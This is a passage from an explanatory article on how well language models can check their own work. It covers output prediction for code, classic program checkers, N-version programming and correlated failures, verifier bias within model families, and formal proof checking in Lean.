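| CWM, trained to write programs and predict outputs | 80.2% | 86.5% |
| CWM, trained only to predict outputs | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to write programs and predict outputs | 68.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained only to predict outputs | 74.6% | 80.1% |

A dedicated checker was therefore 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate. It also did better at choosing among several programs by Qwen2.5-7B, but the candidates in that comparison came from a model trained only to write programs, and their higher quality may explain part of the improvement. Maimon and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble learning to write and check programs at once. The dedicated checker started from the same base model as the producer, so it probably shared many of the producer's false beliefs,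 and its advantage seems to come from being better at checking.

When a model wrote several programs and submitted the one it expected to pass the most examples, accuracy rose by 2 to 8 points. In another test, CWM could revise its program up to nine times using its own predictions of the outputs. It solved 63.2% of the CodeContests problems, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to write programs and 65.3% when the computer ran the examples. On LiveCodeBench, the three figures were 62.3%, 61.0% and 63.8%. On both benchmarks, predicting the outputs improved results about half as much as running the code did.

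These gains required training. With the released version of CWM, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on CodeContests and 7.4 on LiveCodeBench. With Qwen3-32B, it lowered accuracy by 10.6 and 20.1 points. These models often predicted the outputs wrongly and ignored the feedback.

Even the trained model could fix only the errors that the examples exposed. On CodeContests, 17.0% of all programs went from failing the examples to passing them after revision, and 1.2% went from passing to failing. On a larger set of hidden tests, the figures were 10.4% and 5.0%. Some of the revised programs evidently handled the examples but not the general problem.

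The check was somewhat independent because the model made each prediction in a separate context and the correct outputs came from whoever wrote the problem. The separate context contained the program and the input, but not the correct output or the reasoning behind the program. Working through the program made the model use evidence it already had. It had received the example inputs and correct outputs before it wrote its first program, yet the CWM version trained only to write programs failed at least one of these examples on about a quarter of its CodeContests attempts.

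Predicting an output can't replace running the code when the model misunderstands the programming language. Python rounds 2.5 to 2, but a model that predicts 3 may write a program that relies on this and then predict that the program will produce the intended output. Maimon and colleagues also report that models struggle to simulate demanding calculations, such as multiplying large numbers.

### Why the guarantees don't carry over

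Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's proof doesn't depend on how the program works internally, so a language model could take the program's place. If the model multiplied random numbers correctly often enough, ordinary software could split a hard multiplication into random ones, give each to the model in a fresh context and combine the answers, and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee doesn't extend to most other questions because they have no equivalent of adding *r*.

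The year a bridge opened can't be worked out by combining answers to questions about random bridges. The closest substitute is to reword the question. But while the corrector's random inputs are unrelated to the inputs the program gets wrong, each new wording asks about the same bridge and probably draws on the same memory. A model that is right about 95% of bridges can therefore be wrong about this one in every wording.

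A majority vote can make a wrong answer more likely. If a model gives the same wrong year 60% of the time, however the user words the question, the majority of 21 independent answers will be wrong about 83% of the time.

The proofs also separate the unreliable program from a small checker that can be trusted to pick random numbers, add and compare. A language model that checks itself usually uses the same weights to choose the second method, carry it out and decide whether the results agree, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps. Software can compare the answers when they are numbers, as in *ReverseMath*, but explanations and plans are harder to compare.

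Even a perfect comparison wouldn't reveal a false belief that all the routes share. A model that has wrongly learned that a bridge opened in 1913 instead of 1912 may name that bridge when asked which one opened in 1913. It may also calculate from the wrong date that the bridge was 37 years old in 1950. These answers are as consistent as those of the program that multiplied by 7, and only outside evidence, such as a newspaper report of the opening, could show that they are wrong.

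## Checkers that fail on different cases

When no outside evidence is available, people often compare a system's output with that of a second system doing the same task. If one model dates a bridge to 1912 and another dates it to 1913, the user knows to look it up. *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, uses the same idea. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the majority's output is used. If three programs each fail on 10% of inputs, and their failures are independent, the majority fails on only 2.8%, but programs written by different teams don't necessarily fail independently.

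### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let *t* be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on a particular input. Two teams working separately both fail on that input with probability *t*². Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t^2] = (E[t])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

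The first term is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of *t*, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. A variance can't be negative, so the two programs fail together more often than independent ones would, unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose *t* is 0.8 on a tenth of inputs and about 0.022 on the rest. Each program fails on 10% of inputs, but both fail on 6.4%, rather than the 1% expected if their failures were independent. On yes-or-no questions, a monitor that compares the two outputs misses 64% of the first program's errors, because the second program makes them too. A majority of three such programs still fails on 9.1% of inputs, only slightly better than a single program.

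Littlewood and Miller extended the analysis to programs produced by different methods, which may have trouble with different inputs. If their failure probabilities are *t*₁ and *t*₂, both fail with probability

$$E[t_1 t_2] = E[t_1]\,E[t_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(t_1, t_2)$$

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. The table compares three pairs of programs that each fail on 10% of inputs.

| Inputs that are hard | Both fail | First program's errors that the second repeats |
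|---|---|---|
| None harder than the others | 1% | 10% |
| The same tenth for both programs | 6.4% | 64% |
| A different tenth for each program | 0.4% | 4% |

A checker with different weaknesses can therefore be better than an independent one. The covariance matters here for the same reason that the correlation between two samples of evidence matters in Fleming and Daw's model.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

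In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that programs written by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Several programs failed on the same input significantly more often than independent failures would explain. The same team later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

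The dispute that followed was partly about what the experiment meant in practice. The results undermined the very low failure rates that engineers had calculated by assuming independence, but didn't show that voting is useless. Hatton later argued that several versions can be worth having even if their failures are correlated.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of programmers. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models, and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, 27 of these programs never failed and 21 failed at least once. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the 146 pairs of faulty programs in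 different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common fault was in the test for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5. A program with this fault will wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification, and some parts of it were ambiguous, but this fault is a plain mistake in geometry that many models made.

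Their results give Hatton some support. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and majority votes among three programs failed on an average of 131. However, one program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the other 47 averaged 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that one program.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five programming languages. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the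 request.

### Judging one's own family

A second model can also judge a finished answer instead of producing its own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this with 37 models from seven families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, on nine sets of problems ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual questions. The verifying model received a problem and an answer, reasoned in writing, and then called the answer correct or incorrect.

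The researchers measured *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the producer's accuracy without the verifier. A verifier that raises accuracy from 80% to 90% by discarding the answers it flags has a gain of 10 percentage points. If the producer keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, the producer's accuracy approaches that of the accepted answers.

Verifier gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers, slightly larger for answers from its own family, and largest for answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Training two generations of Qwen models to reason had a similar effect. It made them better at solving problems and at judging other families' answers, but more likely to accept their own errors.

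One explanation is that models favour reasoning like their own. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to theirs. They also suggest that a reasoning model has already checked its work while solving the problem, so a second check adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These counts don't measure how good the checks were, since a model can write "wait" without finding anything. Both explanations may be true, because the errors that remain after a model checks its own work will tend to be ones it is bad at detecting.

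The comparison is also uneven because a strong model that judges itself has to find only a strong model's errors, which are probably subtle. When it judges other families, it also has to find the errors of weak models. The producer's accuracy also limits the possible gain, so a producer that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) deals with this problem better. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged every wrong answer from all six without being told which model had written it. The analysis controlled for the leniency of each verifier, the model that produced each answer and the difficulty of each question. Models were still more likely to accept their own errors. This is good evidence that a model has the same blind spots when it checks an answer as when it writes one, even if nothing in the conversation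 marks the answer as its own.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared agreement among several models with one model's judgment of its own candidate answers. Selecting by agreement yielded better answers on all seven problem sets. The paper concludes that a model can't judge its own candidates. That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison changed both the number of judges and their relationship to the producer.

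Lu and colleagues found larger gains on logic, Sudoku and mathematics than on questions of fact. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find. Checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it, so a model from another family can help only if it knows the fact.

### How often different models share errors

Models from different companies have often learned from overlapping text, and one model may derive from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. Models with the same developer, a similar design or a similar size agreed more often when both were wrong. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer had one of the highest rates of agreement, giving the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although no public information linked them. More accurate models also shared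 more of their errors, which makes it harder to use one leading model to check another.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for the fact that some wrong answers are common to nearly all models. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one of them was wrong. They compared this with the agreement expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models gave each wrong answer. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

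Among 38 models, similarity in the meaning of two models' answers to open-ended questions did little on its own to predict which pairs shared errors. A better predictor was how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing the two models' texts together, after correcting for how often each character appeared. The pairs with the most shared patterns averaged 0.167 on the error scale and those with the fewest averaged 0.086, so even the least similar models repeated each other's errors more often than expected by chance.

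Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge labels for products in online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 2.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine models, which were worth 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in about a thousand.

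In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates, found that errors were not distinguishably more alike within a family than across families. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models.

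A different kind of model may be a more useful checker than a different brand of the same kind. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared models that label documents. On one task, pairs of text-generating models shared 52% of their errors on average, while RoBERTa, an older type of model that doesn't generate text, made errors on different documents.

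### The same model with a better procedure

Changing what a checker sees, like changing its model, can change which errors it misses. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and checks proofs for research mathematics. When one session did both jobs, the model tended to accept its own flawed arguments. The researchers' earliest attempts used separate sessions of the same model, which kept the prover's reasoning out of the verifier's context, but the verifier still often missed subtle flaws. Both observations were made while developing the system, and the paper gives no figures for them. The system now gives its verifiers only the problem and the finished proof, and it can use models from several companies.

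The June 2026 revision of the paper, however, reports a good result with one model in both roles. GPT-5.5 checked 214 proofs that it had written and accepted 17, all of which mathematicians judged to be correct. With a sample this small, there would be a 17% chance of finding no errors even if one in ten accepted proofs were wrong. The paper also doesn't report how many correct proofs the verifier rejected, so a very strict check may partly explain the absence of false acceptances.

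The procedure may explain why the same model did better. QED's verifier compares the proof's claim with the original problem word by word, which catches undisclosed changes that make the problem easier. It also looks up each cited theorem at its source, and it goes through the argument step by step only if these checks succeed. *VeriHarness* (2026), which also uses one model as producer and verifier, similarly attributes its success to the verifier having a narrower task, being able to look up evidence for a particular claim, and being able to compare several attempts that disagree.

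Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives an example in which the checking procedure mattered more than the variety of models. Liu and two colleagues had used AI to write a proof of a number theory conjecture that had been open for over 55 years. Several models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked an early draft over twelve rounds and found no error. OSVerify, a system running on an older OpenAI model, found one and suggested repairs for the three places it affected. In OSVerify, one agent breaks the proof into small pieces and proposes possible errors, and a second agent examines each proposal separately.

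This is a single case, and Liu helped develop OSVerify. A more systematic test used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, for every method and limited false alarms to 5% of valid proofs. On one collection of proofs, OSVerify rejected 85% of the invalid ones, compared with 69% for a vote among 16 ordinary verdicts. The model could evidently find many of the errors it missed when asked for an overall verdict, even though its weights were the same. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached a similar point through training.

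### Tests, measurements and formal proofs

Some checks don't rely on any model's judgment. When a computer runs a program, the result doesn't depend on what its author expected. Measurements can check claims about the world in the same way. Someone who mistook an orange dot for a yellow one could measure the colour of its light. The instrument could be faulty, but the person's mistake wouldn't affect its reading.

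Tests cover only the inputs someone chose. A program that fails on 419 in a million random inputs has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, which explains why many of the faulty missile programs could pass. The expected outputs also depend on how someone interprets the specification. If a model misunderstands a request and writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

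Mathematicians can avoid the problem of limited test cases with a *proof checker* such as Lean. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. These rules don't depend on the person or model that wrote the proof. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean as the final check on a system of language models. The system accepts a proof only if Lean reports no errors and the proof contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The check is needed because the proving model sometimes stopped while errors remained. When a cryptography researcher worked with the system to formalise a published result, the work revealed a subtle gap in the original argument.

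In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced proof that a solution to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A Lean proof of about 230,000 lines accompanied the paper. Few people could check an argument of that length by reading it, but Lean's kernel can check all of it.

The Lean proof establishes the formal theorem, but some arguments in the accompanying paper could still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the proof with the paper and found several differences. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of its input than of its output. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. The researchers claim only that Lean hasn't checked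 the paper's version, not that it is wrong.

They also show how such a difference can hide an error. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0, not 1 as it should. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but a reader could mistake this for confirmation of the original argument.

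A formal theorem can also fail to express what its author meant. For example, any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is true, because there are none, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Similarly, if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other and no one notices, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCSAlgBench*, tried to screen out these problems when they translated 398 theorems from computer science papers into Lean. Each candidate translation had to compile. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then both had to agree that a translation back into English matched the original and that the statement wasn't trivial. Only 221 statements passed, and Yang and colleagues still call them provisional. Both models could miss the same mismatch. A person can reduce that risk by reading the formal statement and the definitions it uses,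 which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

### When the more independent checker is weaker

A checker from another family, or a specialised program, may be less able than the producer. Whether it is still useful depends on how often it is wrong and on which answers. Suppose a producer answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. One checker is equally accurate but has trouble with the same tenth of the questions, as in the earlier example. Another is right only 70% of the time, but its errors are independent of the producer's. In both cases, the monitor flags an answer when the checker disagrees with it.

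| Checker | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, same hard questions | 36% | 4% | 93.1% |
| 70% accurate, independent errors | 70% | 30% | 95.5% |

The weaker checker leaves fewer errors among the answers it passes, but it flags 34% of all answers, compared with 7% for the stronger one. If a person can review every flagged answer with little effort, the weaker checker may be the better choice. If the system discards flagged answers or replaces them with the checker's, the weaker checker may do more harm than good. If its accuracy fell to 50%, its disagreement would carry no information, even if its errors were independent.

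Weak members also make votes less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote among all 15 got only 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a wrong majority often looked convincing.

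It can also be hard to tell whether a second checker is more independent or just different. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write proofs under four procedures, then had both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. If GPT-5.5 favoured its own proofs, Opus should have accepted fewer. It did under two of the procedures, accepting proofs for 72 problems to GPT-5.5's 84 in one and 84 to 96 in the other. Under the other two, Opus accepted slightly more, 103 to 101 and 96 to 93. We can't tell which judge was right without experts' verdicts on the disputed proofs.

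More reliable checks usually take more money, time or human effort. The language models alone cost about $50 to $1,000 for each of QED's five successful research projects, and mathematicians then had to read the proofs. The cryptography project took two days, even with an AI system writing the Lean code. For many of the theorems in *TCSAlgBench*, the researchers couldn't produce a formal statement that passed their screening, so Lean had nothing to check.
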